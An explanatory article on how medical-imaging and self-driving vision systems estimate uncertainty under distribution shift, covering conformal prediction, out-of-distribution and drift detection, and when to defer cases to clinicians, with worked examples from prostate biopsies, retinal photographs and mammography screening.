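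The bound is most useful for gradual change, such as an ageing detector, when labelled cases keep arriving. The developer gives each case slightly less weight than the one after it, for example 0.99 times as much. With that factor, if the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage can fall by no more than 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed suddenly k cases ago, coverage can fall by at most 0.99^k, so the developer needs about 300 labelled cases from a new scanner to bring this limit below 5 percentage points. On electricity data that drifted over two and a half years, this kind of weighting raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%.

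If only old images are available for calibration, the bound can be too loose to help. In the scanner example, the old and new score distributions are 0.32 apart. For independent images, the bound allows coverage to fall by as much as 54 percentage points, but the actual loss is 11. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a case in which the bound is uninformative, and derives a tighter one from the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. That gap is 0.16 in the scanner example, so coverage at a fixed threshold can fall by at most 16 percentage points.

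Calculating either distance from new images requires labels, because it uses the scores of the true answers. A hospital that has those labels can recalibrate instead. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical without knowing the densities, and proposes ways to assess the loss of coverage from unlabelled data. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case bears no resemblance to the earlier ones.

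### Updating from observed errors

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate α_t after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.1 and their step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.0005. If the rate starts at 0.1, 23 misses in a row bring it below zero, and the set then includes every possible answer.

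Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target however the data change. At these settings, the difference after T cases is at most 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence, not to each part of it. Unnecessarily large prediction sets on clear days can offset a run of misses in fog in the average, but they don't protect the people on the road in the fog.

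Each update requires the true answer soon after the prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the true value is available each day. In traffic, nobody tells a camera's software whether a shape it passed was a pedestrian. If pathologists check only the biopsies the system finds doubtful, a cancer it confidently cleared may be discovered years later or never.

Wrong feedback also shifts the true error rate away from its target. If one in twenty reports of a hit or a miss is reversed at random, the update keeps the reported error rate at 10%, but the true rate is 5.6%, so the sets are larger than they need to be. If one in ten reports is reversed, the reported rate stays at 10% only if the sets never miss, which means including nearly every answer. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) found that, on small photographs in 100 classes, coverage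 moved further from its target and the sets grew larger as the share of wrong feedback increased.

### Sets too large to use

Coverage alone cannot show that a repair worked, because a set that lists every possible answer always contains the true one. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a repair that needs no labels from the new conditions. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ordinary objects, the repair reached its coverage target only with very large sets.

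Safety margins can have the same effect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the threshold for the worst change within a chosen distance of the calibration data. Under mild motion blur, a version designed for average coverage averaged 90.7%, but only 74.5% of individual trials reached 90%. A wider margin brought more trials up to the target, but the prediction sets grew steeply towards the full list of classes. For fog, the smallest margin tested was enough. A developer would have to know which kind of degradation to expect to choose the margin well.

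When there are only two possible answers, a prediction set that grows from one answer to two becomes useless. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage. In one, 80% of cases get a single correct answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong answer. In the other, 90% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong answer. Both satisfy the same guarantee. When the researchers grouped their seven skin conditions into "benign" and "malignant", most of the sets contained both.

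### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

The most detailed medical test of these methods covers ordinary slides, other scanners and unusual tissue. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. They trained a system on 6,951 biopsies to detect prostate cancer and calibrated it on 837 others, with separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer and a tolerated error rate of 0.1%. If a biopsy's prediction set included both benign and cancer, the biopsy would go to a pathologist.

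| Test biopsies | Number | Errors, system alone | Errors, with sets | Sent to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners | 794 | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Unusual tissue | 179 | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

On ordinary biopsies, the system alone missed ten cancers and raised four false alarms. With prediction sets, it missed one cancer, and a pathologist had to read about a fifth of the slides. However, the formal guarantee is weaker than 0.1%, because the rank rule needs at least 999 calibration biopsies for each answer to guarantee that rate, and the study had 471 benign ones and 366 with cancer. The paper's rule excludes an answer only if the new biopsy scores worse for that answer than every calibration biopsy of that class. This guarantees error rates of about 0.2% for benign tissue and 0.3% for cancer.

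The unusual tissue included rare cancers and harmless conditions that look like cancer. The 2% error rate is calculated over all 179 biopsies, most of which went to a pathologist. Only 36 received a single answer, and three of those (one in 12) were wrong. None of the harmless conditions received a correct single answer. The sets were useful because they sent a pathologist most of the cases that the system would have got wrong, but a clinic could not have relied on the single answers to be right anywhere near 99.9% of the time.

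Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study as a misuse of conformal prediction, because the method does not control the accuracy of single-answer sets. The objection matters less when the tolerated error rate is very low. If 0.1% of all sets miss the true answer and 78% of sets have one answer, at most 0.13% of the single answers can be wrong. That limit depends on the overall guarantee, which did not cover the unusual tissue.

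To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues digitised the same 449 slides on two machines. The error rate of the prediction sets stayed within the tolerated level when training and test images came from the same machine. When the system was trained on images from one machine and read images from the other, the error rate exceeded that level at every setting they tried. Because the slides were the same, the change of scanner alone broke the guarantee. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from another laboratory in Stockholm and on 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

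Olsson and colleagues propose using such failures as an alarm. A statistical test compares predictions on new biopsies with those on the calibration set. It needed 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the changes at the two other sites. The test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a clinic that ran it every week would get two or three a year. It also needs a batch of biopsies, so the first patients after a change would have their results before the test detected it.

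## Can a system recognise that an image is too poor or too unfamiliar to use?

Confidence figures and prediction sets depend on the model's answer, so they can look normal when the model misreads a poor image. An input monitor separately judges whether the image is fit for the model. The three main kinds of monitor can each miss problems that another would catch.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it estimates | What it can miss |
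|---|---|---|---|
| Quality grader | One image | Whether the image is clear enough to read | A sharp image from an unfamiliar scanner |
| OOD detector | One image | How unlike the training images it is | A slight blur that hides small lesions |
| Drift test | A batch of images | Whether the batch differs from a reference set | One bad image among many good ones |

### Grading image quality

Developers usually build a quality grader by asking people to rate a large set of images and then training a network to reproduce the ratings. A clinic can run the grader while the patient is still in the room and retake any photograph it marks as ungradable.

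A person's rating of an image's quality may not match how well a particular model performs on it. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease using photographs that people had rated adequate or better. This table shows how well the network then identified patients who needed referral.

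| Rating | Accuracy | Referral cases caught | Others wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 96% | 67% | 1% |
| Good | 94% | 66% | 2% |
| Adequate | 92% | 66% | 3% |

Wrong referrals increased as image quality fell, but the share of disease cases caught hardly changed, so a clinic worried about missed disease would have learned little from the quality ratings. The table leaves out ungradable photographs because they had no reliable disease grades to test against. The network also performed poorly at every quality rating, because Koch and colleagues built it to study monitoring, not for clinical use.

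Another approach is to define quality by its effect on the model's task, as *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (2021) does for brain scans. It treats a segmentation's uncertainty as the uncertainty expected on a clean scan plus an amount for each kind of corruption. *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality* (2020) added simulated artefacts to 272 clean scans. Its networks output a segmentation and a separate estimate of the uncertainty from each artefact. A radiographer could use those estimates to decide whether to ask the patient to keep still or to change a scanner setting, if the simulated artefacts resemble real ones.

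### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An OOD detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar images, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them.

The simplest score is low confidence, but it has the same weaknesses as confidence itself. In the one-feature example from earlier sections, a new scanner doubles the noise. A threshold that flags the least confident 5% of clean images flags only about 10% of the grainy ones. Free energy, the measure computed from the class scores, does no better if the scores for the two answers are equal and opposite, because both measures then depend only on how far x is from zero, and noise moves many values further from zero.

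Other detectors measure distance in feature space. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's internal features f with their mean μ and covariance Σ over the training images:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The covariance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a new image differs from the mean by 3 in both, the first feature adds 9 to the squared distance and the second adds 0.36. A related approach estimates how densely the training images fill the region around the new image's features. Neither approach works if the network has discarded the signs of degradation, as in the feature collapse described earlier.

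Reconstruction error scores an image without using the classifier's features. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If developers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images.

Autoencoders can also miss some changes in an image. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023) describes a monitor for radiotherapy scans whose autoencoder features barely responded to changes in image intensity, so the developers added a direct measure of intensity around the heart. *A quality assurance framework for routine monitoring* describes a similar system with a second autoencoder, which checks whether the model's organ outlines have plausible shapes.

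*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on images from a small self-driving model car. AUROC here is the probability that a frame from a drive in altered conditions scores higher than a frame from a normal drive.

| Score | Low light | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.46 | 0.45 |
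| Size of internal features | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Reconstruction error was clearly the best of these, but it may not have been responding only to image quality. It also scored 0.81 when the researchers disturbed the steering and throttle but not the camera, because the car drifted off course and its camera recorded unfamiliar views. Some of its success with low light and blur could have the same cause.

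### A perfect result on radiotherapy scans

Monte Carlo dropout was no better than chance in the model-car test, but a version of it worked perfectly in a hospital study. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) used 151 MRI scans from 26 prostate cancer patients to train and tune a network that outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum. They ran each test scan through the network 50 times and averaged the mutual information (the disagreement between the runs) over the whole scan.

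Each of the ten scans of healthy volunteers had a higher average than any of the 65 test scans, which came from ten patients. A warning would have been useful, because the network segmented the volunteers' scans badly. The Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, fell from 86 to 65 for the prostate, from 95 to 78 for the bladder and from 87 to 64 for the rectum.

The two groups of scans were very different, though. The volunteers had no prostate cancer, and their scans were a different type of MRI with different contrast. The patients had fuller bladders because they followed a drinking schedule before treatment. Checking the scan type in the image file might have caught the same mismatch. The test did not include motion, noise or other degradation, and van Lente and colleagues call for tests on scans with severe artefacts before general conclusions are drawn.

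Ten unfamiliar scans are also too few to establish a detection rate. A system with a true rate of 75% would still have a 6% chance of detecting all ten. Complete separation shows that a suitable threshold existed, but a hospital has to choose its threshold before the unfamiliar scans arrive.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false flags if degraded images are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are degraded, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the good images. It will then flag 95 degraded images and 495 good ones.

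| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. In general, if a share p of images is degraded,

$$P(\text{degraded}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{p\times\text{detection rate}}{p\times\text{detection rate}+(1-p)\times\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common degraded images are. If the scores of good and degraded images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99.

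Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more degraded images. With the same bell curves, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% lowers detection to 83%. The detector then raises 99 false flags and 83 correct ones, and misses 17 degraded images instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Retaking a photograph takes a clinic a minute, but staff who find that five flags in six are wrong at the lower threshold may start to ignore them.

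The share of degraded images varies between settings. In the retinal collection that Koch and colleagues used, people rated about 9% of the photographs as less than adequate. At that share, 65% of the original detector's flags would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a car's degradation detector, such as Tesla's, but the car's camera produces many more images. At 30 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 1.5 false flags a second. Combining the scores of several frames can reduce false flags, although neighbouring frames tend to share the same errors.

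### What an OOD detector can learn

Developers often have to build an OOD detector from familiar images alone, because they cannot collect every kind of unfamiliar image in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper they published in 2022 on when this is possible. They call OOD detection learnable if some training algorithm A satisfies

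$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h}R_D(h)\right]\le\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every mixture D of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration. S is a set of n familiar training images, R_D is the average loss on the mixture, and the infimum is the lowest loss that any of the available detectors could achieve. As the training set grows, the algorithm therefore has to approach the best possible detector, whichever unfamiliar images appear later.

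Fang and colleagues prove that a system cannot, in general, learn to recognise unfamiliar images when these can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose two hospitals have the same training images, of which 10% are hazy. At the first hospital, none of the unfamiliar images are hazy, so the detector should accept hazy images. At the second, half of all incoming images are unfamiliar and half of those are hazy, so five in six hazy images are unfamiliar and the detector should flag them. Because the training images are the same, any algorithm produces the same detector for both hospitals, and that detector handles hazy images wrongly at one of them, however many training images there are.

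Even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, a detector cannot always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn to do so if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, a large enough training set would then contain every familiar image, and the detector could flag everything else. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but no real training set could cover them, because even a 64 by 64 pixel greyscale picture with 256 brightness levels has 256^4096 possible versions.

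In theory, detection is more feasible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, as street scenes differ from retinal photographs. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design detectors for particular situations rather than expect one to work in all of them. Their theorems concern images from categories absent from training, so they do not directly cover a blurred photograph of a known disease. Overlap is still a problem there, because a slightly blurred photograph can look like a naturally soft one.

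### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch every error, because models also misread familiar images. Koch and colleagues' retinal network missed about a third of the cases needing referral in test photographs from the same collection as its training set.

A model can also read an unfamiliar image correctly. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, examined this with fetal ultrasound images. Their main classifier identified the body part shown as the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They trained other classifiers on the same images to identify the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body mass index group. They combined each of the four tasks with each of eight methods of estimating uncertainty and trained each combination five times, producing 160 networks.

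With almost every method, the scanner classifiers were best at detecting images from another site and lower-quality images from less advanced scanners in Africa. Wong and colleagues suggest that learning to tell scanners apart makes a network sensitive to texture and noise. Uncertainty from the main classifier worked best for detecting images of other body parts from the original source.

The researchers then used each uncertainty score to decide when the main classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images as the threshold changed. On both sets of images from elsewhere, the main classifier's own uncertainty generally gave better results than the scanner classifier's, even though the scanner classifier was better at detecting unfamiliar images. This is likely because the scanner classifier rejected many unusual-looking images that the main classifier could classify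 correctly.

Hospitals could therefore use different monitors depending on whether they want to detect changes in their images or find doubtful diagnoses. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a monitor by its OOD detection performance for the first purpose and by its abstention performance for the second.

Segmentation studies support the distinction. Lennartz and Schultz (2023), in *Segmentation Distortion*, measured how much unusual internal activations changed a segmentation. This measure tracked segmentation errors much more closely than how far the activations were from those of the training images. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) applies a related idea to brain tumours. It replaces basic statistics of a scan's internal features with those from several training scans, and gives the scan higher priority for review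 if the tumour outline changes a lot.

### Predicting the quality of a segmentation

A monitor can also estimate the quality of a segmentation directly. *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Output Quality Control* (2024) points out that a rule such as "a Dice score of at least 0.8" (on a scale from 0 to 1) is more intuitive than a threshold on an uncertainty score. But these estimates can also fail on new images. In *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022), a quality-control network predicted Dice scores well under artificial shifts but less well under natural ones.

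Lennartz and Schultz (2026), in *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift With Heteroscedastic Regression*, predict both the expected accuracy of a segmentation and the uncertainty of that estimate. "Heteroscedastic" means that the uncertainty can differ from one scan to another. For a true quality q, a predicted quality μ and a predicted standard deviation σ, the usual loss for this kind of regression is

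$$L=\frac{(q-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

A large σ reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a penalty of its own, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error. Suppose two scans both have a predicted Dice score of 0.85, but σ is 0.03 for the first and 0.15 for the second. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true score is below 0.7 is negligible for the first scan and 16% for the second, so a clinic could accept the first and check the second.

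Lennartz and Schultz report that their method filtered out poor segmentations more reliably than a method called score agreement, and kept substantially more good segmentations than monitors based on predictive entropy or anomaly detection. The comparison with anomaly detection fits the ultrasound results, since an anomaly detector can reject an unusual scan that the network has segmented well.

The model also learns to predict σ during training, so a new scanner can make both μ and σ wrong. *Adversarial Perturbations Improve Generalization of Confidence Prediction in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lennartz and Schultz, 2025) presents a training strategy that can be combined with this method. It makes small changes to an image that lower its predicted segmentation quality. At first, these changes had little effect on the true quality, which suggests that the predictor was relying on image features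 that did not reflect it. Adding the altered images to the training data gradually corrected this. On MRI scans of the heart and prostate, the strategy substantially improved the estimates of Dice scores for unfamiliar images.

### Lowering confidence as the image gets worse

A monitor can use the severity of an anomaly to adjust a prediction instead of rejecting the image. Mao and colleagues do this with the predicted probability that their model car will stay safely on its track a few frames later. The method resembles density-aware calibration, but it measures unfamiliarity mainly by reconstruction error.

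1. An autoencoder rebuilds the most recent frames, and the average error becomes a visual anomaly score ρ. It is 0 if the error is no higher than the normal mean and 1 if it is at least two standard deviations above it.
2. A second score δ, also from 0 to 1, measures unusual steering and uncertain predictions of the car's motion.
3. The safety network processes the current frame and eight slightly altered copies, and the system averages the nine probabilities.
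4. The two scores set the temperature, which rescales the log-odds of that average.

The temperature formula is

$$T=T_k\,\exp(w_\rho\rho+w_\delta\delta)$$

where T_k is the usual temperature for a prediction k steps ahead, and the weights w are fitted constants. With invented values of T_k = 1, w_ρ = 1, ρ = 1 and δ = 0, the temperature is 2.72, which lowers a 98% probability of staying safe to 81%.

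Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on normal drives and altered recordings, using eight kinds of image corruption, such as fog and compression. They then tested the method on other kinds of change, including low light and blur. This can work only if the anomaly scores never fall as a corruption gets worse, and if severity matters but the type of corruption does not. For a given predicted probability and given scores, the true chance of staying safe must be about the same for every corruption c:

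$$P(\text{safe}\mid \hat p,\rho,\delta,c)\approx P(\text{safe}\mid \hat p,\rho,\delta)$$

The assumption is questionable because reconstruction error measures how much an image has changed, regardless of which parts matter for driving. Dirt over the sky and dirt over the edge of the road could produce the same score but very different risks. The researchers do not claim to have verified the assumption, but they regard the improvement across four conditions not used in training as indirect support. This table gives ECE for two of these conditions and the mean for all four. The other two are disturbed controls and processing delays.

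| Correction | Low light | Blur | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| Anomaly-informed calibration | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.116 |

Averaging over altered copies accounts for much of the improvement, since it reduced the mean error to 0.162 without either anomaly score. Adding the visual score reduced it to 0.116, and the steering and motion score did not lower it further. This is close to the 0.121 on normal drives, but an average error of about 12 points is still large for a safety estimate.

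The correction also moves every probability towards 50%. With the invented values above, a 5% probability of staying safe becomes 25%, so a car already likely to leave the track appears safer because its camera image is poor. The visual score stops rising at two standard deviations, so the method cannot distinguish a bad image from a much worse one. The tests used 64-by-64-pixel images on an indoor track about 20 metres long, which is very different from a public road.

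### Testing a batch for drift

A clinic may start to receive only mediocre photographs after its best camera breaks. Each photograph resembles some of the training images, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag it, but the overall mix of image quality has changed. Drift tests look for such changes by comparing a batch of recent images with a reference set. Koch and colleagues simulated this with 130,486 retinal photographs and compared three tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

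- The classifier test trains a network to tell reference images from recent ones. If the network's average score differs between the two groups on images it did not train on, the groups are probably different. The test finds out how large a difference chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the images between the groups.
- The kernel test uses learned features to compare the similarity of images within each group with their similarity across the groups.
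- The prediction test compares the distributions of the disease model's own probabilities. For each disease grade, it measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With five grades, each comparison uses a 1% significance level to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

None of these tests needs a diagnosis for the new images. The table shows how often two of them detected a change from photographs of mixed quality to photographs rated only "adequate". Both had already been trained on 1,000 images from each group.

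| Test | 10 new images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 512-pixel images | 14% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier, 96-pixel images | 7% | 23% | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| Kernel, 96-pixel images | 8% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |

A clinic that takes 50 photographs a day would need 22 working days to collect 1,000 new training images and 100 test images, and would still miss the change about one time in five. When all the new photographs were ungradable, the classifier test needed only about 150 new images, or three days of photographs. The prediction test needs no training on new images, so it can start sooner, but it can detect only changes that affect the model's predictions.

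*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that developers usually reduce each image to a short list of numbers before running such tests. The paper builds on CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-ray systems that combines these numbers with the model's predictions and information stored in the image files. Comparing these sources can help staff find the cause of an alarm. For example, a new scanner name in the files suggests that the equipment has changed.

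Gradual drift needs a test that accumulates small changes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several systems that use CUSUM, a control chart that adds up departures from a reference level:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here z_t is the day's departure in standard deviations and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. If k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5, a lasting increase of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about ten days.

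A drift alarm does not show that the model has become less accurate. In one simulation by Koch and colleagues, the new photographs came only from women. The classifier test detected this change 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images, but the disease model's five-grade accuracy was nearly the same for women (88%) as for all patients (87%). The manufacturer would have to investigate the cause and check the model's performance before deciding whether the change mattered.

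## What should happen when the system reports that it is unsure?

An uncertainty report helps a patient or a road user only if it changes what happens next. A system can abstain and pass the case to a person, a clinic can take another picture, and a car can slow down. Each response has drawbacks that have to be weighed against the risk of a wrong answer.

### When to hand a case over

Suppose a wrong answer costs L and handing the case over costs c, in any common unit. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p)L. The system should therefore abstain when

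$$(1-p)\,L > c,\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

With an error cost of 100 and a handover cost of 5, the system answers only above 95%.

The rule fails if p is wrong. In the one-feature example from earlier sections, a network tuned on a clean scanner reports 98% for a noisy image with x = 0.5. The expected cost of answering appears to be 2, so the system answers. The true probability is 73%, so the expected cost is actually 27, more than five times the cost of handing over.

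The handover cost, c, has to include the person's own mistakes. If a doctor's time costs 2 and the doctor misreads 3% of the cases, c is 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5. If poor image quality raises the doctor's error rate to 10%, c rises to 12 and the threshold falls to 88%, because handing over is worth less when the doctor is also more likely to misread the image.

Some mistakes are also more serious than others. If a missed disease carries a penalty of 100, a needless referral 10 and a handover 5, the system should clear patients whose probability of disease is below 5%, refer those above 50%, and hand over the rest.

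### Why a threshold from clean images misleads

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system answers fewer images. The developer ranks test images by confidence, lets the system answer only those it is most confident about, and plots the error rate among those answers against the share of images answered. "Coverage" here means that share, not the share of prediction sets that contain the truth. This table gives four points on the curve for each scanner in the one-feature example.

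| Lowest confidence accepted | Clean: answered | Clean: wrong | Noisy: answered | Noisy: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all images) | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.35% | 82% | 10.4% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.10% | 72% | 8.0% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.02% | 59% | 5.3% |

With the 95% threshold, the new scanner raises the share of images handed over from 10% to 18% and multiplies the error rate among the system's answers by 30. At the costs above, 100 clean images cost 81 and 100 noisy images cost 946. Handing over all 100 noisy images would cost only 500.

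Correct probabilities would reduce the cost to 405, but the system would then hand over two-thirds of the noisy images, nearly seven times the original workload. It could answer only about 7% of the noisy images if it had to restore the original error rate of 0.35%. A clinic can keep the workload constant by always handing over the least certain 10%, but then 12.6% of the answers on noisy images are wrong.

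The ranking by confidence still holds in this example, but it failed in a small test reported by Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*. They trained an ensemble of three networks to judge cardiovascular risk from ultrasound images of the neck arteries. Its error-detection AUROC was 0.75 on images from the original collection but 0.44 on 87 images from another hospital. For those 87 images, referring the most uncertain cases would have been no better than referring cases at random.

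The same uncertainty score still distinguished the second hospital's images from the original ones, with an AUROC of 0.79. That could have justified handing over every image from that hospital, but not selecting only some of them. With only 87 images, 0.44 may not differ from chance. The two sites also defined "high risk" differently, so image changes may not explain the whole drop.

### What each recipient can use

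A radiologist has time to look at details. A calibrated number supports the cost rule, a short prediction set lists the alternatives to rule out, and an uncertainty map shows where to look. In *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, Korreman and Ren (2025) propose using such maps to guide corrections to tumour and organ outlines. They warn that a map can overwhelm clinicians, for instance by marking uncertainty no larger than the usual disagreement between experts. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a qualitative study of chest X-ray reading, found that clinicians could use information on why the system flagged a finding, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail.

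A screening programme handles too many cases to study a map for each one, so it needs a route for every image, such as an automatic result, a human reading or a repeat image. Suppose a retake has a loss of 1, handing over has a loss of 5, and an automatic answer after a successful retake has an expected loss of 1. Retaking first, and handing over only if the retake fails, then has a lower expected loss than handing over immediately if the retake has more than a 25% chance of success. A photograph blurred by movement probably meets that condition, but one clouded by a cataract probably does not.

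A driver cannot study a probability or an uncertainty map while the car is moving. An alert with a plain instruction is more helpful, provided it comes early enough for the driver to look up and take control. The risk of a handover therefore depends on the driver's attention, and it can exceed the risk of letting the system continue for a few seconds while it slows the car.

The planner, the software that chooses an automated vehicle's path and speed, can respond by degrees. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking at rate a, the stopping distance is

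$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that begins braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs 41 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. If fog limits reliable detection to 30 metres, the planner should stay below about 58 km/h, or slower on a wet road. It can also leave more room around a cyclist whose position is uncertain. If visibility keeps falling, it can bring the car to a safe stop, preferably off the road, because a car stopped in a foggy lane is a hazard.

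The planner's response to uncertainty can't depend only on the confidence of detected objects, because the detector assigns no confidence score to a pedestrian it misses. The planner also needs an input monitor that estimates how far the camera can see.

### Systems that choose between the machine and the clinician

A deferral system decides which cases a model answers and which go to a person, and some of these systems learn the decision from examples. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to an existing method of this kind. On the task of finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, their version deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the older one, with the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

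The best-known example is CoDoC, which researchers mainly from Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The earlier preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes how it works.

1. The developer collects tuning cases, each with the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.
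2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups: diseased patients the clinicians judged correctly, diseased patients they misjudged, and the same two groups of healthy patients. It smooths these estimates because tuning sets often contain few cancers.
3. From these it calculates, for every score, whether the clinicians or the model would do better. A chosen weight sets the balance between finding disease and avoiding false alarms.
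4. It defers new cases whose scores fall where the clinicians have the advantage.

CoDoC thus accounts for the clinicians' errors as well as the model's, and it needs nothing from the model except its score. The researchers simulated its use on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. When CoDoC chose which cases to defer to this process, readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7 and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same.

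The benefit depends on people and models making different mistakes. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. For the other two, the researchers tuned a more flexible version directly on the test cases, which gives the best result any rule based on the confidence score could achieve. Even that version brought almost no improvement.

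They also applied the British mammography setup to a new American population, where the diagnostic model did worse. After tuning CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, they could raise sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2) over a single radiologist without losing specificity. The number of human readings fell by 55%. As with calibration and prediction sets, the improvement relied on labelled cases from the new site. All these results came from simulations using past readings, and radiologists who receive only the cases that were difficult for a machine may read them differently.

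In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system in use in German breast screening. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with mammography equipment from five manufacturers. The system labelled 56.7% of examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and left the uncertain remainder unlabelled. Radiologists still read every mammogram. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, the system displayed an alert with the suspected location and prompted the radiologist to look again.

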